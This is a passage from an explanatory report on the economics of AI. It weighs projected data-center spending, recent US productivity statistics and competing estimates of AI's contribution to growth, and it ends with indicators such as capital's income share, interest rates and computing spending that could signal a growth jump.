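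Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6 percent of GDP a year. That would be a larger share of the economy than the railroad, highway and telecommunications booms. But Furman estimates that even if spending rose by another half a percent of GDP every year, GDP at the end of 2028 would be only 0.7 percent higher than without the boom. If the boom ended and the gains in share prices disappeared, growth would be about half a point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

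These estimates leave out any productivity gains from using the data centers. Furman thinks such gains are starting to appear but calls the signs "debatable and not large."

### Whether AI has raised productivity yet

American labor productivity grew by 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025, an average of 2.5 percent. That is above the 2.2 percent that nonfarm business has averaged since 1947, but below the pace of 1995–2004. Three years is a short time to judge by, and the figures are still being revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported growth of 1.4 percent for the second quarter of 2026, then raised it to 2.1 percent.

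Brynjolfsson thinks a lasting rise in productivity is beginning. In a *Financial Times* article summarized in The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. Statisticians had lowered their count of new jobs by about 403,000, while GDP appeared to have grown at a rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter, which implied that fewer workers than previously counted were producing more. Brynjolfsson interpreted this as the upward part of the J-curve, in which firms begin to profit from the training and reorganization they paid for earlier.

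Data released on February 20, 2026 replaced the fourth-quarter figure with GDP growth of 1.4 percent, held down partly by a government shutdown. An article from *The Economist*, reprinted in Mint, used the new data to estimate productivity growth of about 1.9 percent for 2025. In March, the first official figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics showed that productivity rose 2.8 percent from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, close to Brynjolfsson's estimate. The annual figure, which compares the whole of 2025 with the whole of 2024, is now 2.3 percent.

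Even the higher figures would not show that AI was the cause. *The Economist* gave several other explanations:

- Output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of the years since 1950, so the gap in 2025 was not unusual.
- Tighter immigration policy reduced the number of workers in industries with low productivity, such as construction. This raises the average even if nobody produces more.
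- Much of the growth in output came from investment. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that productivity gains were close to zero after they removed its effect.

Brynjolfsson accepts that the data are noisy and that a trend takes several quarters to confirm. The Decoder notes that he co-founded Workhelix, which helps businesses adopt AI.

Data on how people use AI give a more direct estimate. According to Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, 37 percent of American workers used generative AI in August 2025. *The Economist* cites a later figure of 41 percent for November, up from 31 percent a year earlier. But most of them used it for only a small part of the day. Generative AI accounted for 4.1 percent of work hours in late 2024 and 5.7 percent by the middle of 2025. A review of studies in real workplaces found that people were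 15 to 30 percent more productive when they used it. The gain in productivity from the additional use is therefore about

*1.6 percent of hours × 15 to 30 percent = 0.24 to 0.48 percent*

This matches *The Economist*'s estimate that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth over the year. The magazine calls the estimate almost certainly too generous, because it assumes that workers use all the time they save productively. For AI to add a full point a year through time savings, its share of work hours would have to rise by 3 to 7 percentage points every year.

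However, hours of use will understate AI's contribution as agents do more of the work, because an agent that completes a task unattended takes almost none of a worker's time.

Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 company executives, who used AI for only about an hour and a half a week. Nine out of ten had not yet seen a measurable effect on labor productivity. The result casts doubt on the claim that firms are already profiting from their reorganization. But many companies have no reliable way to measure the output of people who write reports or plan strategy, so executives could miss a gain of a percent or two.

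Carollo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in work mostly finished in June 2026. Companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. AI's effect on total productivity seems small, and the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. They found some effect on early-career workers and in a few occupations. They still expect large and lasting effects on productivity, and think growth could rise further over the next several years.

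### Which signs would come first

If AI raises growth slowly because some tasks still need people, the first sign should appear in firms' spending on computing. Because of the Baumol effect, that spending would level off as a share of income even as firms used much more computing, and pay would rise for the work that AI cannot do. Productivity might grow faster for some years, as in 1995–2004, and then slow. Capital's share of income need not rise, and in the slow version of Jones and Tonetti's model it eventually settles at about 36 percent.

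If growth jumps because machines replace labor, capital's share of income should rise first, and by a lot. The income figures in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues imply that this share rises from about 39 percent to about 54 percent. A 15-point rise by 2030 would mean several points a year, compared with a trend of about half a point. Annual data would show a change that large within a year or two, even if economists still disagreed about productivity.

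A jump in growth also requires machines that can build more machines with little human help. To look for this, the Stanford lab traces each dollar spent on electronics back through the supply chain and calculates the share that becomes income for owners of capital. That share would be 100 percent if machines did all the work. It has been flat or slightly falling, so making computers seems to need as much labor per dollar as before.

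Financial markets could react before either of these. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise before growth jumps. Real interest rates are high enough that the lab counts them as mild evidence, but heavy borrowing to build data centers would also raise them. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that markets have responded strongly to news about AI, while data on output and jobs show few signs of a broad transformation. Its economists suggest watching whether that gap closes.

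Spending on data centers is a poor guide to which of the two outcomes is coming, because firms would build them in either case if they expected large profits. The shortage of memory chips makes the spending harder to interpret, since part of the increase pays for higher prices. A better test will come when chip factories catch up with demand and computing gets cheaper again. If firms then spend a smaller share of their income on computing, σ is still below 1, as it has been for computing equipment since 2000. If they spend a larger share year after year while prices fall, computers will have started to replace the inputs that used to limit them.
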